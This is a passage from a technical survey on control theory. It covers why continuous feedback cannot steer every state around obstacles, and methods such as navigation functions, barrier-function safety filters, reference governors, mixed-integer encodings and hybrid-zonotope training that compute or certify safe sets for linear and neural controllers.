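The general result is that the basin of attraction of a stable equilibrium, the set of all states that the loop brings to it, has no holes. Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, cites a theorem of Milnor's that this basin can be smoothly deformed into the whole of Euclidean space. In his example, a dog wants to reach a cat behind an obstacle, and at some position it has to choose abruptly between left and right. Kvalheim and Koditschek (2021), in *Necessary conditions for feedback stabilization and safety*, use the related fact that a stable set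 of any shape has the same number of holes of each dimension as its basin. A single point has no holes, so its basin has none either.

Robotics researchers met this limit in the 1980s. Koditschek (1987), in *Exact robot navigation by means of potential functions*, explored to what extent a robot can navigate by always moving downhill on an artificial potential function. Rimon and Koditschek (1988), in *Exact robot navigation using cost functions*, stated that when there are obstacles, no smooth vector field takes every free point to the goal.

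Later researchers sometimes overlooked this limit. In 2016, Romdlony and Jayawardhana proposed proving safety and stability together with one smooth function, and gave examples with bounded obstacles. Braun and Kellett proved in *On (the existence of) Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions* that such a function can exist only if the unsafe set is unbounded. Some trajectories pass a bounded obstacle on the left and others on the right, so by continuity some starting state in between has a trajectory that does neither and never reaches the target. Braun and Kellett also published the objection as *Comment on “Stabilization with guaranteed safety using Control Lyapunov–Barrier Function”*.

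This limit depends on holes and has little to do with convexity. An L-shaped room is not convex, but it has no hole, so the argument does not rule out a continuous controller that brings every position in it to one target. The pendulum's state space has a hole even without obstacles, because the angle wraps around after a full turn. *On topological properties of closed attractors* (2025) uses the pendulum as the basic example. No continuous feedback can bring it upright from every state, but feedback with a single jump can.

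The conflict arises only when the starting set surrounds the pillar. If all starting states lie in a box on one side, a continuous controller can steer them all past the pillar on the left.

A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so the limit applies to every such network that sets the command directly, however large it is or however long it is trained. A sampled loop with a continuous controller can still bring the whole band to the target, but only if some state jumps across the obstacle between samples. If each state on the band slid along a straight segment to its next position and no segment crossed the obstacle, the band would have to come free without crossing it, which is impossible. The octagon loop has such jumps. Its admissible set contains a complete ring of starting states around the obstacle at (0.6, 0), all of which reach the origin, but the smooth spiral would take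 some of them through the obstacle.

### Giving up a thin set of starting states

The theorem does not determine how many starting states fail. Rimon and Koditschek reduce them to a set of zero area, such as a line in the plane. Their robot follows the steepest way down a navigation function, a smooth landscape with its only minimum at the goal and the same maximum height along every wall. For round obstacles, they start from

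‖q − g‖²ᵏ / β(q),

where q is the robot's position and g the goal. The function β is positive in free space and zero on every wall, so the landscape rises without limit near a wall. They then rescale the heights to lie between 0 and 1, which leaves the valleys and passes in the same places.

The method depends on the exponent k. For any arrangement of separate round obstacles in a round workspace, every large enough k provably gives a valid navigation function. Raising k pushes the unwanted critical points towards the obstacles and ensures that none of them is a minimum.

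For example, with the goal at the origin, a round pillar of radius 1 at (3, 0) and no outer wall, the only unwanted level point is a saddle behind the pillar. It lies at (5.19, 0) for k = 3 and at (4.23, 0) for k = 10. A robot that starts on the line behind the pillar stops at the saddle, while one that starts slightly to one side goes around the pillar and reaches the goal. Starting very close to the line is safe but slow, because the landscape is almost flat near the saddle.

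*Robot Navigation Functions on Manifolds with Boundary* (Koditschek and Rimon, 1990) extends the construction to every space that can be smoothly and reversibly deformed into one with round obstacles.

In a plane, a room with M pillars has at least M saddles if the controller points inwards along all walls. This follows from the Poincaré–Hopf theorem, which assigns +1 to a stable resting point and −1 to a saddle. These values sum to the Euler characteristic of the region, which is 1 − M for a disc with M holes. The goal contributes +1, so the other resting points must sum to −M. *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions* (de Sa and Ames, 2026) uses the same theorem to prove that a continuous, safe controller on a bounded region must have a resting point if the Euler characteristic is not zero. For a disc with one hole it is zero, so the controller may keep the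 state moving forever, as in the ring example.

Other designs can fail from far more than a line of starting states. A safety filter, a relative of the runtime shield, changes a controller's command as little as possible while keeping the state safe. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies the unwanted resting points that such filters create on the boundary of the unsafe set. For a bounded unsafe set in the plane, it shows that the number of these points is odd. If there are 2l − 1 of them, l are saddles and the rest can be stable traps.

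The shape of the pillar can determine which case occurs. Suppose a robot's original controller drives it straight towards the origin, with velocity (−x, −y), and a filter removes any motion into the pillar on contact. Behind a round pillar of radius 1 centred at (3, 0), the robot slides around the side unless it arrives exactly at (4, 0), so only a line of starting states fails. If the pillar is instead a square whose far side runs from (4, −1) to (4, 1), the filter leaves only the velocity (0, −y) along that side, so the robot slides to the middle and stops. Every start behind the pillar with |y| < x/4 ends there. With slightly rounded corners, the square pillar has three unwanted resting points, the trap at the middle of the far side and a saddle at each far corner, which matches the count for l = 2.

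Braun and Kellett give a similar pair of examples for the method they criticise. With an obstacle centred at (2, 2), the trajectories that fail start on the diagonal behind it. When they move the obstacle to (2, 0), the function has a local minimum behind the obstacle, and trajectories from a whole area of starting states near the axis fail.

Mestres and colleagues find stable traps even when the safe region is convex. A better controller can often turn a trap into a saddle. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) starts from a controller that has a stable trap on the edge of a round obstacle. After training, all the plotted trajectories reach the origin. The paper concludes that one unstable resting point remains, the best possible result for the linear controllers it considers. But Mestres and colleagues also describe a non-convex obstacle that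 creates a stable trap for every stabilising controller, so training does not always help.

### Switching and noise

A discontinuous controller can avoid the conflict. The simplest rule is to pass on the left if the robot is left of a line behind the pillar, and on the right otherwise. With perfect measurements, this works from every starting state. Near the line, however, small measurement errors can change the decision at every step, so that the robot alternates between left and right and, on average, moves straight towards the pillar.

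Trained controllers have the same weakness. *Hysteresis-Based RL* (2022) shows that policies trained with two standard methods, PPO and DQN, lose their robustness to small measurement noise near such decision points. The paper's remedy is hysteresis, a memory of the last decision. For example, a robot that has chosen left might change to right only when its measured position is 0.2 m to the right of the line, and change back only at 0.2 m to the left. Measurement errors smaller than 0.2 m then cannot make it switch back and forth.

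The topological argument no longer applies because the command depends on memory as well as position. For a simple system in which the command sets the velocity directly, Berkane, Bisoffi and Dimarogonas (2019) use hysteresis to steer around a spherical obstacle in any number of dimensions, and guarantee convergence from every obstacle-free state. *Unsafe Point Avoidance in Linear State Feedback* presents a switching controller for linear systems that must avoid the area around one unsafe point, a task that continuous feedback cannot solve.

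Adding noise is another way to free a trapped state. In *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds*, Elamvazhuthi (2026) adds random motion to a controller that heads straight for the target. The strength of the noise is the square of the distance from the target, so the noise vanishes at the target, which remains stable. Elsewhere, the noise eventually moves the state out of any trap. He proves that the state reaches the target with probability 1 from every starting point in a connected region with a smooth boundary.

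The proof assumes that the walls reflect the state, so it assumes safety rather than proving it. An engineer would still have to ensure that a real robot turns back before it touches them. Convergence can also be very slow. Elamvazhuthi notes that with a non-convex obstacle the state may show metastability, meaning it stays near a trap for a long time before it escapes.

### Averaging two safe actions

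The same difficulty arises in a single decision. Suppose a robot is 4 m from a pillar that extends 1 m to each side of its path. Steering 20° to either side moves the robot 1.46 m sideways by the time it reaches the pillar, which is enough to pass. The average of these two headings is 0°, which leads straight into the pillar, so the set of safe headings is not convex.

A network that learns from examples can produce exactly this average. In behaviour cloning, the network imitates recorded actions, often by minimising the squared difference. If half of the examples use action −1 and half use +1, the expected error of an action u is

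½(u + 1)² + ½(u − 1)² = u² + 1,

which is smallest at u = 0. *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) reproduces this with a robot that pushes a block past an obstacle. The training data contain 100 demonstrations, half to the left and half to the right. Behaviour cloning learns to push the block forwards into the obstacle. The paper's own method succeeds because it does not predict an action directly. It looks for a state closer to the goal, and such states lie to the left or to the right.

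Generative policies are meant to avoid the average by sampling actions, sometimes going left and sometimes right. Many of them use a continuous function to turn a random number into an action. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) shows that this limits how well they can separate the two choices. The function must either change very sharply or produce some actions in between that nobody demonstrated.

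Suppose the random number is uniform between 0 and 1, the function produces both left and right actions, and every action between −0.5 and 0.5 hits the obstacle. If the function's slope is at most L, it must take an interval of length at least 1/L to get from −0.5 to 0.5. The policy therefore chooses an unsafe action with probability at least 1/L, which means at least 10 per cent when L is 10 and at least 1 per cent when L is 100.

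## Methods that accept non-convex regions

In the octagon example with an obstacle, a tool restricted to convex regions can certify an area of at most 1.70, although the safe starting states cover 3.20. Linear programs can certify the full 3.20 because the loop is linear and the obstacle is a polytope. Curved obstacles, moving set-points and neural networks need other methods, most of which researchers have tried only on small systems.

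### Cutting patches out of a convex set

For a safe region made of several convex polyhedra, Pérez Soler and colleagues start from the maximal invariant set for the region's convex hull and remove parts of that set. The hull contains every safe state, so its maximal invariant set contains the maximal invariant set for the safe region.

For the octagon loop with its square obstacle at (0.6, 0), the idea works as follows:

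1. The convex hull of the safe region is the full square, so the usual algorithm returns the octagon after eight linear programs.
2. For k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, a linear program tests whether any state in the octagon enters the obstacle after exactly k steps.
3. If such states exist, they form a convex patch, which the program removes. If none exist, the program stops.

Testing can safely stop at the first empty test because the octagon is invariant. Any state in the octagon that hits the obstacle after k + 1 steps first moves to a state in the octagon that hits it after k steps. So if no state in the octagon hits the obstacle after k steps, none can hit it after k + 1.

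The tests find patches for k = 0 to 7 and none for k = 8, so nine tests and the eight earlier programs give the exact set. The procedure skips the coNP-hard part of the redundancy test, which is checking whether earlier patches already cover a new one. A redundant patch takes up memory but does not change the set.

The number of tests depends on how fast the loop settles. The program needs 71 tests with a shrinking factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9. If the equilibrium lies inside the obstacle, every test finds a patch and the program never stops, so an engineer should first check that the equilibrium is safe. The method works best with a list of obstacles, because a list of free regions can leave exponentially many parts of the hull uncovered.

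Pérez Soler and colleagues compare their algorithm with the existing generic one and call theirs efficient. They demonstrate it on two examples and apply the result to predictive control.

### What Aegis would need

Aegis checks whether a box of starting states lies inside the maximal admissible set. With obstacles, this set is a polytope with convex patches removed, and the check still needs only linear programs. It takes one program per inequality of the polytope and one feasibility test per patch, for a total of 16 for the octagon with eight patches.

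Suppose the starting states are |x₁| ≤ 0.4 and |x₂| ≤ 0.4. This square is 0.1 away from the obstacle, but the test for k = 1 fails. It can return the corner (0.4, −0.4), which moves to (0.509, 0), inside the obstacle. If the limits are 0.39, all 16 programs succeed. Aegis could use the state from a failed test as a counterexample and adjust its linear controller as it does now.

The same approach also works for the version that treats the network as a disturbance, because a convex obstacle enlarged by all possible disturbances is still convex. However, obstacles can make this version much stricter. In the octagon example, disturbances of up to 0.05 per step can accumulate to 0.598 in each coordinate. This is within the outer limit of 1, but the obstacle begins at 0.5, so a state at rest could end up inside it and no starting state is safe. The disturbance would have to stay below about 0.042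 per step, so Aegis would need a tighter threshold.

### A circle in new coordinates

Linear programs can also handle curved limits if they treat products of state variables as new coordinates, the lifting that Athanasopoulos and Jungers use. For example, a state avoids a round obstacle with centre (−0.5, 0) and radius 0.25 if

(x₁ + 0.5)² + x₂² ≥ 0.0625.

Substituting p = x₁² and r = x₂² turns the constraint x₁² + x₂² + x₁ ≥ −0.1875 into a single linear inequality, p + r + x₁ ≥ −0.1875. The algorithm for the maximal admissible set can then run in the new coordinates.

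One of their examples is small enough to follow by hand. The safe region is the disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1, and the loop is

x₁ → 1.0216x₁ + 0.3234x₂

x₂ → −0.6597x₁ + 0.5226x₂.

Let q = x₁x₂. The disc becomes p + r ≤ 1, and the safety condition at each later step is also linear in p, q and r. At every step, a linear program maximises the left side of the new inequality subject to the inequalities already on the list and the bounds p ≥ 0, r ≥ 0 and −0.5 ≤ q ≤ 0.5, which hold everywhere in the disc.

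| Step | New inequality | Maximum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.479p − 0.029q + 0.378r ≤ 1 | 1.493 | Add it |
| 2 | 1.727p + 0.708q + 0.253r ≤ 1 | 1.538 | Add it |
| 3 | 1.436p + 1.194q + 0.369r ≤ 1 | 1.251 | Add it |
| 4 | 0.855p + 1.077q + 0.453r ≤ 1 | 1.004 | Add it |
| 5 | 0.364p + 0.598q + 0.395r ≤ 1 | 0.694 | Stop |

The inequality from step 4 is unnecessary. The program reaches its maximum of 1.004 at p = 0.03, q = 0.5 and r = 0.97, but no state has these products, because q² must equal pr. Such points can make the algorithm run longer but do not change its answer. Every safe state satisfies every inequality on the list, so an extra one removes no safe states.

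Athanasopoulos and Jungers report six iterations for this system. They prove that the algorithm stops if the loop is stable and the safe region is bounded with the equilibrium in its interior. The region can be unbounded in new coordinates, as in their example with the polynomial limits, so they add a bounding polytope to the stopping test.

The method also covers loops that switch between several matrices. In the earlier example where the linear-programming test for invariance failed, the full algorithm finds the maximal admissible set after eight iterations, with 14 polynomials, five of them redundant. In another example with two matrices, the safe region is a disc with two smaller discs and an ellipse removed. The algorithm finishes after five iterations with 36 polynomials, and the resulting set is disconnected.

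### Matrix inequalities

Wang, Jungers and Ong, in *Computation of the maximal invariant set of linear systems*, avoid the false points with a stronger redundancy test. The test combines the earlier inequalities with non-negative weights, as in the inclusion test for polytopes, but the functions are quadratic in the state, and the combination minus the new function must be non-negative everywhere.

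In the disc example, take 0.8 of the inequality from step 3 and 0.2 of the disc's own inequality. Subtracting the left side of the inequality from step 4 leaves

0.494x₁² − 0.122x₁x₂ + 0.043x₂².

This is never negative, because 0.494 × 0.043 is greater than (0.122/2)². The inequality from step 4 is therefore redundant, and the algorithm stops after three iterations, as Wang and colleagues report.

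Finding the weights requires solving a semidefinite program, as does searching for polynomial barriers. With 12 state variables, the program's matrix has 13 rows, whereas lifting to degree two requires 90 coordinates.

The method also accepts limits that are not polynomials. It requires each such function H to stay close to a linear one on the safe region:

|H(x) − H(0) − h·x| ≤ (L/2)‖x‖²

Here h is a fixed vector and L a fixed number. H then lies between two quadratic functions. To prove a new limit, the test uses the upper quadratic for the new limit and the lower quadratics for the limits already on the list. This makes the test harder to pass, but a failed test again only adds steps. The final set uses the original functions and is exact.

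In a non-convex example from Wang and colleagues, the state must stay inside a disc, avoid two round obstacles of radius 0.25 and satisfy one more quadratic constraint. The algorithm stops after eight iterations, and it also takes eight when they add a constraint containing a square root. All their examples have two state variables, and they report iteration counts but no running times. *Computation of the maximal invariant set of discrete-time linear systems* extends the approach to switched linear systems and some special nonlinear systems.

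### Steering by set-points

The methods above check a controller with a fixed target. A reference governor is an add-on that leaves the controller unchanged but continually adjusts its set-point so that the system never breaks a limit on the way to its target. It uses the maximal admissible set, which contains all safe pairs of set-point and state.

Burlion, Schieni and Kolmanovsky (2021), in *A Reference Governor for linear systems with polynomial constraints*, compute this set by lifting. Polynomial limits often arise when a controller cancels a machine's nonlinear behaviour, because simple limits on the command then become curved limits on the state. In their aircraft example, a limit on the elevator force becomes a polynomial constraint of degree three.

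The second example is a vehicle that moves in a plane and must avoid a circle of radius 2. It has four state variables and two set-point coordinates, and the obstacle adds 21 products. Adding the obstacle raises the number of iterations the algorithm takes from 154 to 188, and the number of inequalities it returns from 90 to 217. The obstacle inequality as printed would keep the vehicle inside the circle, but this is probably a misprint.

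Burlion and colleagues must solve a non-convex optimisation problem to choose the first set-point, but after that they need only a simple bisection at each step. The time step of 0.5 seconds is long for this task. Along each axis, the vehicle has a top speed of 5 and can move 2.5 between samples, so its path could cut across the edge of the circle.

### Moving between convex pieces

*Dynamically Feasible Planning and Control in Complex Environments* (Castroviejo-Fernandez and Kolmanovsky, 2026) presents a governor for regions made of many polytopes that touch along their faces. Suppose a robot moves on the floor |x| ≤ 4, |y| ≤ 4 around the square pillar |x| ≤ 1, |y| ≤ 1. An engineer divides the free floor into four rectangles, with one on the left, one on the right, and two shorter ones above and below the pillar.

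1. The program builds a convex bridge between each pair of touching rectangles. It drops the shared edge from both lists of inequalities and combines the rest. For example, the left rectangle (−4 ≤ x ≤ −1, −4 ≤ y ≤ 4) and the top one (−1 ≤ x ≤ 1, 1 ≤ y ≤ 4) give the bridge −4 ≤ x ≤ 1, 1 ≤ y ≤ 4.
2. It computes a maximal admissible set for each rectangle and each bridge, eight in total.
3. It searches for a short route through the pieces and places two intermediate set-points at each shared edge, one on either side.
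4. At every time step, it moves the set-point as close as possible to the next intermediate one while keeping the pair of set-point and state in the current admissible set.

The bridge lies inside the two rectangles, so it contains no part of the pillar. The governor can always keep its previous set-point, because each admissible set is invariant. Castroviejo-Fernandez and Kolmanovsky prove that the system stays safe at every sampled time and that the set-point reaches its target in finite time. The governor stores its place on the route, so the topological limit on continuous controllers does not apply.

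If all the pieces are boxes, the program can avoid most of the computation by computing one admissible set per coordinate and scaling or shifting it for every box. This works because scaling or shifting a linear limit does the same to its admissible set, and the admissible set for several limits is the intersection of their individual sets. The table gives averages over 100 random three-dimensional scenes for a system with six state variables.

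| Obstacles | Free boxes | Admissible sets | Time to divide the free space (ms) | Time for bridges and admissible sets (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 | 83 | 1 | 8 |
| 10 | 52 | 202 | 4 | 17 |
| 30 | 207 | 850 | 450 | 108 |
| 50 | 397 | 1,657 | 5,584 | 297 |

Castroviejo-Fernandez and Kolmanovsky say that the number of boxes grows exponentially, but their figures show much slower growth. Increasing the number of obstacles fivefold, from 10 to 50, produces 7.6 times as many boxes. Dividing the free space is the slow part, and they do it with a simple algorithm of their own.

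They also report that adapting the sets is five orders of magnitude faster than computing each one separately. They estimated the time for separate computation by multiplying the number of sets by 10.87 seconds, the time for one set, which gives about five hours for 50 obstacles. Adapting the same sets takes 0.055 seconds, plus 3.26 seconds of preparation that does not depend on the obstacles. If the comparison includes that preparation and the division of the free space, the speedup is closer to 2,000-fold.

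In the most realistic test, a simulated quadcopter flew among 35 buildings, with the free space represented by 141 boxes. None of 140 flights from different starting positions hit a building, and 138 came within a centimetre of the target in 105 seconds or less. The governor took at most 3 milliseconds per time step. In another test, a satellite moved around a spacecraft through 84 free boxes and completed both manoeuvres shown within 14 minutes.

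The method is conservative because the state must enter the admissible set of each piece on the route before moving on, and a faster safe path may bypass those sets. The method also needs a resting point in every piece and on every shared face, so it cannot handle limits such as a minimum airspeed. It cannot connect separate parts of a region, and its guarantees assume a linear loop without disturbances.

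### Obstacles in mixed-integer programs

A solver can choose the route itself if the program expresses "outside the obstacle" with 0/1 variables. The usual encoding gives each face of the obstacle one variable and uses a large constant to switch inequalities off. For the square pillar on the same floor, a constant of 5 is large enough:

- x ≥ 1 − 5(1 − b₁)
- −x ≥ 1 − 5(1 − b₂)
- y ≥ 1 − 5(1 − b₃)
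- −y ≥ 1 − 5(1 − b₄)
- b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄ ≥ 1

If b₁ = 1, the first line requires x ≥ 1, so the robot is to the right of the pillar. If b₁ = 0, it requires only x ≥ −4, which is true everywhere on the floor. The last line requires the robot to be beyond at least one face. As with ReLU units, a constant that is too small removes states without warning. With 3 instead of 5, the program would exclude every position with x < −2.

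The program needs these variables only when it must constrain the state to be outside the pillar. One example is the redundancy test for a region with holes, which checks whether the state can be safe from step 0 to step k but unsafe at step k + 1. This test needs the constraint at every step up to k.

With m obstacles of F faces each, this takes m × F × (k + 1) variables. One square pillar over steps 0 to 10 requires 44 variables, and there are about 4.2 million ways to choose one face per step. Three pillars require 132 variables, with about 7 × 10¹⁹ possible choices. Solvers rule out most of these choices early, but the running time still grows exponentially in the worst case.

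### Invariant sets for neural models

A neural network can also represent the machine instead of the controller, when engineers learn the machine's dynamics from data. In *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) look for a control invariant set of such a model. From every state in this set, some permitted command keeps the next state in the set.

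The method takes a ReLU network that predicts the next state, a box of permitted commands, and a safe region of any shape with a non-empty interior. It covers the inside of the region with small boxes, then uses interval bounds and mixed-integer programs to find boxes from which the system can return to the current set. It removes the rest and repeats until nothing changes, which must happen eventually because there are finitely many boxes.

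Extending the earlier one-unit example shows the effect of the box size. Suppose the next state is 1.2 − |x| + u, where the command u is between −0.1 and 0.1, and the safe region is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. If |x| < 0.1, the next state exceeds 1 for every allowed command, so the largest control invariant set is [−1, −0.1] ∪ [0.1, 1].

Intervals of width 0.1 reproduce this set exactly. With intervals of width 0.25, the method must discard everything between −0.25 and 0.25, because the two intervals there contain unsafe states, and it keeps 83 per cent of the true set. In both cases, the computed set has two separate parts, although the safe region is convex.

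The size of each mixed-integer program grows linearly with the number of neurons, but the time to solve it can grow exponentially. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does for piecewise-constant barriers. Li and colleagues use the resulting set in a model predictive controller, so that if a safe plan exists at one step, another exists at the next. They test it in a lane-keeping simulation of a car.

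### Training against a non-convex unsafe set

If a neural controller fails verification, an engineer usually has to retrain it and hope. Chung and Kousik (2025), in *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*, use the failed check to guide the training. They store sets as hybrid zonotopes, which have the form

c + G₁z + G₂b, with A₁z + A₂b = d.

The entries of z range from −1 to 1, and each entry of b is either −1 or 1. Each choice of b gives one polytope, which may be empty, so a b with n entries can describe up to 2ⁿ polytopes. For example, 0.4z + 0.6b describes the two intervals [−1, −0.2] and [0.2, 1].

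Each ReLU unit adds one entry to b, four entries to z and three equations, so the description grows linearly with the number of units. The exponential work comes only when a solver has to decide whether a set is empty.

The training works as follows:

1. A program computes the exact set of outputs for a given set of inputs and intersects it with the unsafe set. Both the inputs and the unsafe set can be non-convex.
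2. It finds the smallest scale r at which the inputs still lead to an unsafe output. If r = 0.7, the inputs would have to shrink to less than 70 per cent of their size before the network became safe. The network is safe if r > 1.
3. Training changes the network's weights to increase r. An exact mixed-integer program gives no useful gradient, so the training uses a linear relaxation of it.
4. Every five iterations, an exact mixed-integer program checks whether the network is now safe.

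Chung and Kousik used convex sets in their first experiment so that they could compare their new method with their earlier one. For a network with 20 units, the new method took 0.11 seconds and the old one took 27 minutes. The old method timed out at 30 units, while the new one trained a network with 240 units in 48 seconds. Chung and Kousik ran each case only once. For the largest network, computing gradients took almost all of the training time, and the exact check took only 0.3 seconds.

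A second experiment trained a controller to keep a double integrator inside a union of two convex regions. Describing everything outside this region took 84 continuous variables, 22 binary variables and 60 equations. The controller had only three ReLU units and became provably safe after 625 training iterations, which took 12.6 seconds. Chung and Kousik found the training very sensitive to its settings. It did not reach a safe controller with a higher learning rate or a simpler optimiser.

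They also trained a motion planner, in 13.7 seconds, for a car that drifts into a parking space between obstacles. The proof for this planner depends on the maximum error of a learned model of the car, and they estimated that maximum from samples.

### A network that can only give safe commands

*ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) adds a final layer that moves every unsafe command into a union of safe polyhedra, so safety does not depend on successful training. For the robot 4 m from a pillar 2 m wide, a heading is safe if it is at least about 14° to the left or right. If the network proposes 3° to the right, the final layer changes this to 14° to the right.

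The method needs a piecewise affine model of the machine and a control invariant set made of polyhedra. From these, it computes which pairs of state and command lead back into the set. Fixing the current state at each time step then gives the set of safe commands, which is a union of polyhedra. A second network estimates which polyhedron is nearest to the proposed command, and the method solves a small optimisation problem to find the closest point in it.

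A bad estimate cannot make the command unsafe. It might send the robot 14° to the left instead of the right, but both headings avoid the pillar. The output can jump when the choice of polyhedron changes. This avoids the topological limit on continuous controllers but makes the command sensitive to measurement noise near the jump.

Chung and Kousik tested ShardNet on the same double integrator and region. The network had to imitate a simple linear policy as closely as the safety limits allowed.

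| Controller | Safe throughout the region | Imitation error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 0.000008 |
| Repair with hybrid zonotopes | Yes | 0.8 |
| ShardNet | Yes | 0.3 |

ShardNet was safe before training began, so training could focus on imitation. The guarantee still depends on the engineer supplying a control invariant set. Chung and Kousik call this requirement non-trivial and say it limits them to simple systems. ShardNet also solves an optimisation problem for each corrected command, which slows it down.

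### Learned Hamilton–Jacobi certificates

A second part of *ShardNet* learns the invariant set. Hamilton–Jacobi methods assign each state a number that shows whether any controller can keep the system safe from there. Chung and Kousik use a version, called a Q-network, that depends on both the state x and the command u. It has to meet two conditions:

- If Q(x, u) ≤ 0, then x satisfies the safety limits.
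- If Q(x, u) ≤ 0, then at the next state x′ some permitted command u′ gives Q(x′, u′) ≤ 0.

A controller that always chooses commands with Q ≤ 0 then stays safe forever. As with neural barriers, the certified set need not be convex.

Training alternates with verification. The program searches for points that seem to break a condition, then trains the network to correct them. An earlier method by Li, Hu, Yang and Liu (2025) uses approximate bounds to find these points, so it also penalises safe points, which makes the certified set smaller than necessary. Chung and Kousik use an exact mixed-integer program to confirm each apparent violation before training on it.

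Checking the second condition for all states at once is much harder, because the program would have to search for the worst state and the best command together. The method therefore trains another network to propose the command. If the network's commands never violate the condition, the proof is complete. If a command violates the condition at a state where a better one would not, the method retrains that network and leaves the certificate unchanged.

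For a double integrator and a certificate with 64 ReLU units, Chung and Kousik certified a set three times as large as with Li and colleagues' earlier method. Training took 113 iterations instead of 444. Li and colleagues had not published their settings, so Chung and Kousik may not have reproduced the earlier method at its best.

Chung and Kousik then ran ShardNet from 3,000 starting states for ten steps each. It caused no violations with either verified certificate. With an unverified one, about 20 runs broke a safety limit and about five reached a state where no command satisfied Q ≤ 0. They acknowledge that mixed-integer programs and sampling scale poorly with the number of state variables, and that correcting some points can make others unsafe.

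### How the methods compare

| Method | Controller | Region | Accuracy | Largest case shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull with parts removed | Fixed linear | Union of polyhedra | Exact | Two numerical examples |
| Lifting | Fixed linear or switching, or linear with a governor | Polynomial limits | Exact, with possible extra steps | 4 state variables, 2 set-point coordinates, one round obstacle |
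| Quadratic relaxations | Fixed linear | Quadratic and some other smooth limits | Exact, with possible extra steps | 2 state variables, 5 limits |
| Governor over convex pieces | Linear with a moving set-point | Connected union of polytopes | Conservative | 6 state variables, 50 obstacles |
| Invariant sets for neural models | Any, with a ReLU model of the machine | Any region with an interior, covered by boxes | Conservative | Simulated lane keeping |
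| Training with hybrid zonotopes | ReLU network | Union of polytopes | Exact check, but training may fail | 240 units with convex sets; 3 units and 2 state variables for non-convex invariance |
| ShardNet | Any network with an added final layer | Control invariant union of polyhedra | Exact for the given set and model | 2 state variables, 13,251 polyhedra |

The governor's example is the closest to a practical scene, with six state variables and free space divided into hundreds of pieces, but the method requires a linear closed loop. Hybrid zonotopes and ShardNet both handle non-convex invariant sets for neural controllers, but the published examples use a double integrator, which has only two state variables. If the loop is linear and the obstacles are polytopes, an engineer can use the patch method, which needs only linear programs and gives the exact answer.
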